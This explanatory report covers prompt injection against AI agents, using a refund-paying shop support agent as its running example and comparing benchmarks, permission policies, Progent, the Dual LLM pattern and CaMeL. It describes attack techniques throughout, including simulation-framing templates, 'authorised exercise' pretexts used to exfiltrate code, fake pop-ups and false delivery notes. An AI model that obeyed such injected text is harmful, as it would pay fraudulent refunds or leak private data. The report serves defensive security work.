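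Many of the texts that beat the detectors looked like ordinary office messages. Some presented the harmful step as something company policy required for the task. A detector strict enough to flag such messages would also flag a lot of legitimate mail. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and they block unsophisticated attackers.

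### The 2026 competition

Whole models did better than add-on defences, at least when measured per attempt. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a public contest with several developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

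The same contest's results look very different when counted by scenario. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that entered the final count (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady rate, and participants did not run out of working attacks even against the strongest models.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. That condition makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user might notice something odd in the reply. It matters less to the shop, because the support agent's reply goes to the customer, who may be the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts regardless of what it said in its reply, nearly twice its headline rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in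 between 1% and 3% of attempts.

Other features of the contest made attacks easier than usual. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent.

Attackers can sometimes reuse an attack on different models. The 44 attacks in the contest's benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other competing model, whereas attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A single template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with special controls, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Developers could train a filter to recognise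 that template, but Dziemian and colleagues interpret its wide success as evidence of a weakness in how models in general learn to follow instructions.

### Rates for current models

Developers have since replaced most of those models, and their own tests show large improvements. Anthropic's internal test for agents that use a web browser has 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reported that, without added safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded about 31% of the time. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), citing Anthropic's results, reported that the rate fell to 3.7% for the later Claude Opus 5 and that no attack succeeded in any scenario with safeguards on.

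The 3.7% is probably a share of attempts, since no whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives that percentage, whereas the zero is a count of scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent will encounter, a true failure rate of 2.3% per scenario would still produce no failures about one time in 20. The zero also does not show how well input filtering would work alone, because the safeguards both check what the model reads for injections and review risky actions before they take effect.

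Anthropic also published results on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, which then used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from an existing collection, so the results do not show what an attacker could achieve by studying Claude Opus 5 in particular.

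Buyers cannot easily compare the developers' own reports on injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covered injection in four settings, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered only connections to outside services, tested with known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

Independent figures became easier to find in December 2026, when Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For injection, it gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks will compromise a model. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, had the highest, at 94.3%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, was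 compromised 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

Gray Swan is independent of the developers but has ties to them. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the contest paper, and Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes. Nvidia came last on the injection test, which is some evidence that the partnership did not bias the results in Nvidia's favor. The tracker now uses version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so a difference of a few tenths of a point from the summer's figures means little.

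The shop's risk depends heavily on which model it chooses. With 15 tries each, 2.3% of attackers succeed against one model and 94.3% against another. A company that picks an open-weight model to save money may need to spend some of the savings on other defences.

### What a rate means over many emails

If each hostile email has a 2% chance of working, and the emails succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 of an attacker's emails fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. The chance that at least one works is

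1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

A rate of "2% within 15 attempts" already accounts for repeated attempts. Under the same assumption, it corresponds to about 0.13% per email, so at least one of 20 emails would succeed about 2.7% of the time. Confusing the two kinds of rate would make the risk estimate wrong by a factor of twelve. The table shows this calculation for several of the rates above.

| Rate as reported | Equivalent per email | At least one success in 20 emails | At least one success in 100 emails |
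|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per attempt | 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.2% per attempt (Claude Opus 5) | 0.2% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 2.3% within 15 attempts (Gemini 4 Argon) | 0.16% | 3.1% | 14% |
| 94.3% within 15 attempts (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 17% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Real attacks are not independent of each other, though it is convenient to assume they are. Suppose one type of hostile email in ten works 20% of the time and the other nine never work. The average chance per email is again 2%, but an attacker who picks one type at random and sends it 20 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten he picks a type that never works. Test results show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts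 had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

Attackers can raise their success rate by reusing what has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that makes the support agent pay a $100 refund, and it keeps working half the time. About 100 more emails would use up the day's 50 refunds and cost the shop $5,000. The first success may take hundreds of attempts, but after that the original rate of 0.2% understates the risk.

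A customer can also answer the agent's replies and adjust the next message. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* described tests of 15 models in which attackers typed directly into a conversation. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% over several turns, but against Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Attacks on the support agent arrive in content it reads for someone else, so these rates do not transfer to it. They do suggest that a test with single emails can overstate or understate a model's resistance.

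The number of hostile emails a shop should expect is harder to estimate. Injections certainly occur outside the laboratory. Google reported in April 2026 on injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated attacks on commercial products. But a search of web pages counts hostile texts rather than successful attacks, and it doesn't cover private email. The shop's exposure also depends on what an attacker can gain, and strangers have an obvious reason to attack an agent that pays refunds.

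### Training on more attacks

Developers usually respond to a successful attack by adding it to the training data. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a test of whether a larger collection of attacks makes a model safer. The researchers ran two published programs that generate injections by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the training tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

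The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it against attacks it had not seen. The strongest of these attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 (27.5%) against the other version. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded. The version trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups they tried.

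He et al. attribute part of the gap to repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, reinforcement learning rewards it for using the trick again. Both programs have measures to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. A model trained on thousands of these rewordings may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

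PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack program an extra reward for finding a new technique. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On two small models, ready-made attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the same 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. These attackers used a small model to write their text, and might have succeeded more often with a larger budget.

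The training did not make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of them, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before. A detector can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because discarding a suspicious document also discards the information the agent needs from it. Under one attack, an agent behind PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks, compared with 58.10% for the PIPETTE agent, although PromptGuard blocked slightly more of the attacks.

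PIPETTE is evidence that training can produce real gains, at least on small models. It also undermines common sales claims based on the number of successful attacks a product was trained on, because a million attacks may be versions of only a few tricks.

### Hostile input that gives no suspicious instruction

Most filters look for text that tries to redirect the model. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested attacks that look like ordinary parts of a web page. They added pop-ups to copies of ten familiar websites, asking visitors to sign in again, confirm that they were human or allow notifications. The button led to an attacker's page or started a download, but its destination did not appear on the screen. An automated attacker could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

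The final pages made the agent complete the attacker's goal in about 92% of runs, averaged over ten defence setups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. That average overstates the effect of adapting the pages, because the agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and the original pop-ups had already succeeded against it in about 90% of runs with no defence. The results for a detector called SnapGuard show the effect more clearly. For agents that receive the list, SnapGuard had held the attack's success rate to 15.9%, and the final pages raised it to 80.6%.

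Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their original attack pages. It caught all of those attacks, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot agents and 76.7% for the other agents, up from 1.1% for both before retraining. The hostile and harmless notices looked so similar that the detector could stop the hostile ones only by stopping many harmless ones too. The attack pages also worked on two other open-weight models without further changes. These results don't measure how a leading commercial model would do, and they aren't comparable to Claude Opus 5's 3.7%, which comes from a different test.

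The support agent can also meet input that is even harder to filter. Suppose a customer can edit the delivery notes on her order and adds what looks like a warehouse worker's confirmation that the kettle came back undamaged. The entry is false, but it contains no instruction and does not mention an AI. The agent reads it, applies the shop's rule that returned goods earn a refund, and pays. By the usual definition this isn't prompt injection, because the model followed the shop's instructions throughout, so none of the success rates for injection would include it.

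A filter that was better at interpreting text would not solve this problem, because a genuine note from the warehouse could use exactly the same words. The difference lies in who wrote the entry and whether the kettle is on the shelf, and a filter can't determine either from the text alone.

### Testing a filter before relying on it

Leading models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, which is the best support for the claim that the problem is nearly solved. On Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell by almost 90% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and an outside tester now finds that several models resist 15 varied attacks more than 97% of the time. That may be enough for an agent that summarises news for one person. But the support agent reads mail from anyone, all month, and can pay out money, so the shop's risk grows with the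 number of attempts even if the success rate per attempt is low.

The shop can measure part of that risk on a test copy of its agent, with dummy orders and a payment account that holds no money. It should start with honest emails, including angry and oddly worded ones, and record how many the agent handles correctly with the filter on and off. A tester who knows how the filter works can then try to get a refund on an order that does not qualify. The tester needs several hundred attempts and should see the agent's replies, as a real customer would. The tester should record successes per attempt and the number of distinct techniques that worked, then send each successful email ten more times to see how often it works again.

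A small shop may not have anyone skilled enough to test the filter well, in which case failing to break it would prove little. The shop can at least ask its supplier better questions. Help Net Security suggests asking how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how the agent held up against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. The shop should also ask whether a quoted percentage counts attempts, scenarios or attackers with several tries, and it should repeat its own tests when the supplier changes the model.

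One of the dummy orders should contain a false delivery note. If the agent pays a refund because of the note, the shop will have to make the agent check returns against a warehouse record that customers cannot edit, since a stricter filter will not help.

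## Deciding which tools and permissions the agent gets

Some hostile emails will get past any filter, and the harm they can then do depends on the agent's tools. The shop can limit that harm by first removing every tool the job does not need. For the tools that remain, it can narrow the arguments, which are the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as an order number or an amount. It can also cap amounts and rates, and have a policy check refuse every call that no rule allows.

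### A policy for the support agent

The first step is removing tools the agent doesn't need, since the shop then needs no rules for how the agent uses them. A ready-made mailbox connector might let the agent delete mail, forward it and search years of correspondence, when its job is only to read one email and answer it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultants, describes several tests in which agents reached information or performed tasks that should have been off limits. In one test, the consultants asked an agent for a detailed list of its tools. An attacker may be able to do the same, so the shop's policy has to work even against someone who knows what is in it.

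Tool arguments need limits because the model may fill them with an attacker's text. Mandiant's testers used SQL injection to retrieve records from an order management system through AI interfaces such as a chatbot's order-number lookup. Allowing only digits in order numbers would block such text. Removing an argument altogether is safer still. If the refund tool has no destination argument and always returns money to the card used for the purchase, no email can redirect the money to another account.

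The support agent's whole policy might look like this:

```
The harness supplies these facts. The model cannot change them.
    sender = the address that the current email came from
    order  = the database record for the order number in the call

ALLOW look_up_order(order_number)
    if order_number contains only digits
    and order.customer_email equals sender

ALLOW refund(order_number, amount)
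    if order_number contains only digits
    and order.customer_email equals sender
    and amount is more than $0
    and amount + earlier refunds on this order is at most $100
    and amount + earlier refunds on this order is at most the price paid
    and the agent has made fewer than 50 refunds in the past 24 hours

ALLOW reply(text)
    if the agent has not yet replied to this email
    and text contains no links except to the shop's own site

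REFUSE every other call, and pass the email to a member of staff
```

The harness has to supply the sender's address and the order record. If the model supplied the address, an injected email could make it give the address of whichever customer owned the order. The reply tool takes no recipient argument, so the harness always replies to the address it compared with the order and ignores any separate reply address in the email.

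A sender can forge a customer's address, but under this policy the reply still goes to the customer and any refund to her card. The rule about links stops the forger from using the shop's reply to send her to a fake website.

### The most a hijacked agent could refund

With these limits, the largest possible loss through refunds is

$100 × 50 = $5,000 in any 24 hours.

Small changes in wording would raise that figure. If the count restarted at midnight, an attacker could trigger 50 refunds just before midnight and 50 just after, taking $10,000 within minutes. If the $100 limit applied to each refund rather than each order, the agent could refund a $300 order in three parts. The policy check also has to record each refund before releasing the payment, because otherwise several copies of the agent running at once might all read a count of 49 and each issue a fiftieth refund.

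One attacker would struggle to collect the full $5,000, because he would need 50 orders of at least $100 placed under email addresses he controls. He could still make the shop lose money, without gaining any himself, by forging emails from customers whose order numbers he knows.

The shop could also cap the total refunded each day. Suppose it normally pays 20 refunds a day, averaging $38 each, or $760 in total. A cap of $1,500 would cut the largest possible loss by 70% and leave room for nearly twice the usual amount. But refunds for a faulty batch of kettles could reach the cap without any attack, and an attacker could deliberately use it up to make honest customers wait for staff.

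Rate caps are useful even when nobody attacks. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a Mandiant case in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. At roughly $3.30 a call, a cap of 500 calls an hour would have limited the bill to about $1,700.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

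A policy limits each tool separately, but tools can also be dangerous in combination. The best-known example is the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Outside communication is easy to overlook, because any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link can pass stolen information to an attacker (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). A single tool server may provide all three parts of the trifecta. The official server for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, could read bug reports that anyone can file, read private code and propose changes in public.

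Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, as a refund does.

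A session ends when the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval.

The support agent as first described, which can access every order and write to anyone, has all three properties under both definitions. The shop could comply with Meta's rule by removing any one of them.

| What the shop removes | What the agent still does | What the shop loses |
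|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Handles refunds that customers request by picking an order and a reason from menus | Automatic answers to complaints in customers' own words |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Answers general questions about delivery and returns | Order lookups and refunds |
| State changes and outside communication | Drafts replies and proposes refunds | Automatic handling, since staff would have to check about 333 emails a day |

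The trifecta would allow a version of the agent that pays refunds on its own but leaves the replies to staff, because a refund to the original card reveals almost nothing to a stranger. Meta's rule would forbid it, since the agent would still read strangers' mail, use the payment service and change state.

Meta's rule has a gap too. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that it treats the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, although that combination can do harm without any private data. For example, a support agent that cannot access orders but can email anyone could send fraudulent messages from the shop's address. Meta says the rule does not cover spam or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

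A broader criticism is that useful agents often need all three properties. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar writes that people want an agent that reads their data, understands outside information and acts on it, and that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. McKerchar writes for Sophos, which sells security products, but Meta also concedes that its rule fits some popular uses poorly, such as background jobs in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. The support agent also needs all three properties, because it cannot answer strangers about their orders without reading their mail, reading the orders and replying.

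Both rules treat each property as either present or absent, but a policy can grant a property in part. Under the shop's policy, the agent can read only the current sender's orders and can write only to that sender. An injected email could therefore make the agent reveal little beyond what the sender could have obtained by asking. This is true only if the harness handles each email in a fresh context. If the agent remembered earlier emails, it could reveal one customer's address to the next.

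### How Progent adapts permissions to a task

The support agent does the same job all day, so one policy can cover all of its work. A personal assistant might summarise a report in the morning and pay a bill in the afternoon, and a single policy that allowed both tasks would give each one permissions it doesn't need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy check whose rules change with the task.

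Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the rules. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. When a call is blocked, the agent normally receives the reason and an instruction to continue the user's task another way.

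People write the rules that always apply. An organisation, the agent's developer and the user can each add some, and a fixed order of priority determines whose rules take precedence. A language model writes the remaining rules for each task. At the start of the task, its input contains only the user's request and the list of tools, so text from an attacker has not yet reached it.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the updates with a user who asks an agent to do whatever a to-do email from Alice requires. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on the workplace chat service Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes rules for reading mail and posting. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that recipient. One of the emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole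 inbox to an outsider. If the injection also works on the policy-writing model, that model may propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

Progent distinguishes these updates with a simple test. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, which the owner can set to come from a person, from fixed rules for each tool, or from a standing decision to accept or refuse everything.

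Suppose a policy allows refunds of up to $100 on order 4417. Lowering the limit to $38 narrows the policy. Replacing the rule with one that allows $10 on order 4418 expands it, even though the amount is smaller, because the old policy refused every refund on that order. In the to-do example, the rules for reading mail, posting, and forwarding the inbox all need approval. An approver who refuses the forwarding rule stops the attack even though it worked on the model.

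### What tests of Progent found

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% with no defense to 1.0%, for an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent completed about as many of its users' tasks with Progent as without it. The first policy, without updates, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

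For the 1.0% figure, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies. The guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval contributed little to it.

The Progent evaluation also excluded two attack tasks that try to steer a travel agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent does not try to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so the exclusion is reasonable for testing what it was designed to do. The shop's false delivery note is the same kind of attack, so the results do not cover it.

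The paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections. Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which people can easily get wrong, and hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver check addresses the second objection only if somebody reviews the expansions it flags.

Shi and colleagues also attacked their system with an automated attack program and with text aimed at the policy-writing model, including instructions to permit more tools. The attack success rate rose only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the policy-writing model would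 allow it. The table gives averages over three runs, with attack success as a share of test cases.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of users' tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

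The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, possibly because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. It was a single handwritten template, whereas the attackers who broke the 12 filters revised their texts until they worked. Narisetty and colleagues used only eight user tasks in each setting, left out the travel tasks and did not try an attack confined to actions the policy already allowed. The email and calendar tasks are weak evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defence. Without those tasks, the average still falls from about 39% to about 6%.

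The study is not peer-reviewed and comes from people who build security tools of the same general type. It describes its result as consistent with the idea that fixed checks outside the model are harder to beat than filters, but not as proof of it. It also cites a retest of Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, where Progent assigned unsuitable policies and blocked too much.

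### Fixed policies and policies a model writes

The main drawback of model-written policies is that they block legitimate work. In the small-model test, Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack by about 40%. Banking tasks were unaffected, but completion of Slack tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. A stronger model writing the policies would probably do better, as GPT-4o did in the original study. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. If the support agent handles 10,000 emails a month with three model calls each, its monthly total would rise from 30,000 calls to 450,000.

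Agents are especially hard to secure on tasks that depend on what they find along the way. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on such tasks, and none combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Many defences had looked effective on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed outside information, which the agent rarely needed for those benchmarks. Defences that control the agent's actions could cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or could refuse so early that the agent became unusable for complex work.

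A fixed policy needs no extra model calls, and the shop can read it, test it and know it will be the same tomorrow. Its mistakes are also easier to predict. If 3% of customers write from an address that does not match their order, the policy will send staff 300 emails a month, or ten a day. The shop can decide whether that is acceptable, or add a way for customers to confirm a second address.

The support agent would gain little from a new policy for each email. Progent's first policy is safe to generate because it is based on a trusted user's request, but the shop always makes the same request, which is to handle the email. Only the email changes, and if a model read it to decide on permissions, an attacker who wrote the email could influence them. Model-written policies make more sense for a personal assistant whose owner sets a different task each time, as long as fixed rules still cover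 payments and other serious actions.

Whichever kind the shop chooses, it can find many mistakes before customers do. McKerchar recommends first running a policy engine in a mode that only records what it would have refused. This mode gives no protection, so the shop should use it on a test copy of the agent and replay old emails through it. Someone should then read each refusal before loosening a rule, because some of the old emails may have been attacks.

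### Harm from allowed actions

A policy can work exactly as written and still allow an attack. In a test that Help Net Security describes, Mandiant's consultants persuaded an internal assistant that managed a company's code that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it a token for their own GitHub repository. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code to the outside account. The company needed to approve specific GitHub accounts rather than the whole site, and to limit which tokens the assistant could use.

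A list of permitted commands also doesn't fully describe what an agent can do, because a command's effect can depend on its settings and the environment it runs in as well as its name. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users choose commands that the agent may run without asking. A flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-22708 let attackers use permitted commands to cause harm.

McKerchar suggests replacing open-ended access to the most sensitive services with tools that have a fixed format. The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program makes the network request. An injected instruction then can't change the address or add a command. But the agent can no longer improvise, and somebody has to write a definition for every new connection, which is a small job for the support agent's three tools.

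Even with a narrow tool, the policy check can't prevent some harms. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks on the agent's written answers. The shop's policy limits who receives a reply and which links it contains, but an email with injected instructions could still make the agent promise a customer a lifetime guarantee.

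The policy check also cannot distinguish a legitimate refund from one caused by an injected email if both satisfy every rule. To tell them apart, the shop would need to know which information led the model to make the call, and the order number and amount do not show that.

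## Keeping untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions

Some designs try to prevent instructions in untrusted data from leading to a tool call. As in a prepared SQL statement, outside text may fill in a value, such as an order number, but only trusted instructions decide which action the agent takes. This separation is harder to build for an agent than for a database query, and it limits what the agent can do.

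### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes instructions from the trusted user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

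Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model requests that the controller display $VAR2. The privileged model has handled only the variable names, so instructions in a hostile email can't reach it.

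The exception is when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because an answer such as "damaged item" cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection also fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

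*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a further flaw, found later by researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model that extracts the address may return the attacker's instead of Bob's. The privileged model never sees the address, so it will take the actions the user asked for but send the document to the attacker.

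### Six patterns and what each gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents.

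| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request that is not on the list | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course because of what it reads | Alter values in the planned calls, such as the text of an email |
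| Map-reduce | Separate copies of the model each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that require reading several documents together | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Plans that depend on free text | Corrupt the quarantined model's answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Rewriting the program because of what it reads | Alter values that the program handles |
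| Context-minimisation | The harness deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to the user's own wording | Influence the step the model chose before the deletion |

Checks on tool calls don't stop untrusted text from influencing what an agent writes in its reply. Context-minimisation helps with this. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to make it offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The harness then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes the quote from the query's result alone. If the support agent wrote its replies this way, using only the order record and the outcome of the refund, a customer's email couldn't make it promise a lifetime guarantee. But the reply also wouldn't answer any other question in the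 email, such as whether the lid was dishwasher-safe.

Fixing the list of tool calls in advance can give less protection than it appears to. If an assistant's plan is to search the user's mail and answer a message, a hidden instruction in that message can still change what the assistant searches for and make it hide the results in its reply as invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public folder.

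### CaMeL on one support email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which tackles the problem with Bob's address. CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern and also records where every value came from.

Take the email about the kettle in order 4417. Before anything reads it, the privileged model receives the shop's standing instructions and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the plan might be:

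```
email  = get_email()
kind   = quarantined_model("What does the customer want?", email,
             answer: "damage refund", "question" or "other")
number = quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", email,
             answer: digits only)

if kind is "damage refund":
    order = look_up_order(number)
    refund(number, order.price)
    reply("We have refunded your order.")
otherwise:
    pass the email to a member of staff
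```

An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out a program line by line, then runs the plan. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns "damage refund" and "4417". The interpreter rejects any output in the wrong format, so an email containing instructions to forward the customer list can at most produce a wrong category or number.

As it runs, the interpreter attaches a tag to each value, recording the value's sources and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their sources. This is the value's provenance, and the shop's rules can refer to it:

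| Value | Provenance | What the shop lets it influence |
|---|---|---|
| Category of request | The email, through the quarantined model | Which branch of the plan runs |
| Order number | The email, through the quarantined model | Which order to look up, if that order belongs to the sender |
| Price | The shop's own price field, found with the order number | The amount of the refund |
| Delivery note | A field that customers can edit | Nothing in the refund decision |

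Before making the refund call, the interpreter applies the rules. The amount's tag shows that it came from the price field, the order's email address matches the sender, and the refund is within the usual limits, so the interpreter issues the $38 refund. If the email had tricked the quarantined model into answering 4418, another customer's order, the sender would not have matched that order's email address and the interpreter would have refused.

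Checking provenance can also stop the false delivery note, which no filter could recognise. Suppose the refund tool's rule allows a refund for returned goods only if the warehouse's own record confirms the return. A confirmation taken from the delivery note is tagged as coming from a field that customers can edit, so the interpreter refuses the refund however convincing the wording is.

An attacker can still make the quarantined model report damage when the kettle is fine, but he could get the same result with an ordinary email claiming the kettle is damaged. Much of the design's benefit for the support agent is that it reduces prompt injection to ordinary lying, which the shop already has to deal with.

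### CaMeL's results and side channels

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. No attack within its threat model succeeded. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that models process and suppliers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. A shop that spends $200 a month on its model would pay about $550 to $560 with CaMeL.

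The quarantined model only extracts values, so a smaller, cheaper model may be good enough, which would reduce that cost. As Willison points out, it could even run on the user's computer, in which case the company that supplies the privileged model would never receive the contents of the emails. The rules are a more lasting burden because somebody has to write them and keep them up to date.

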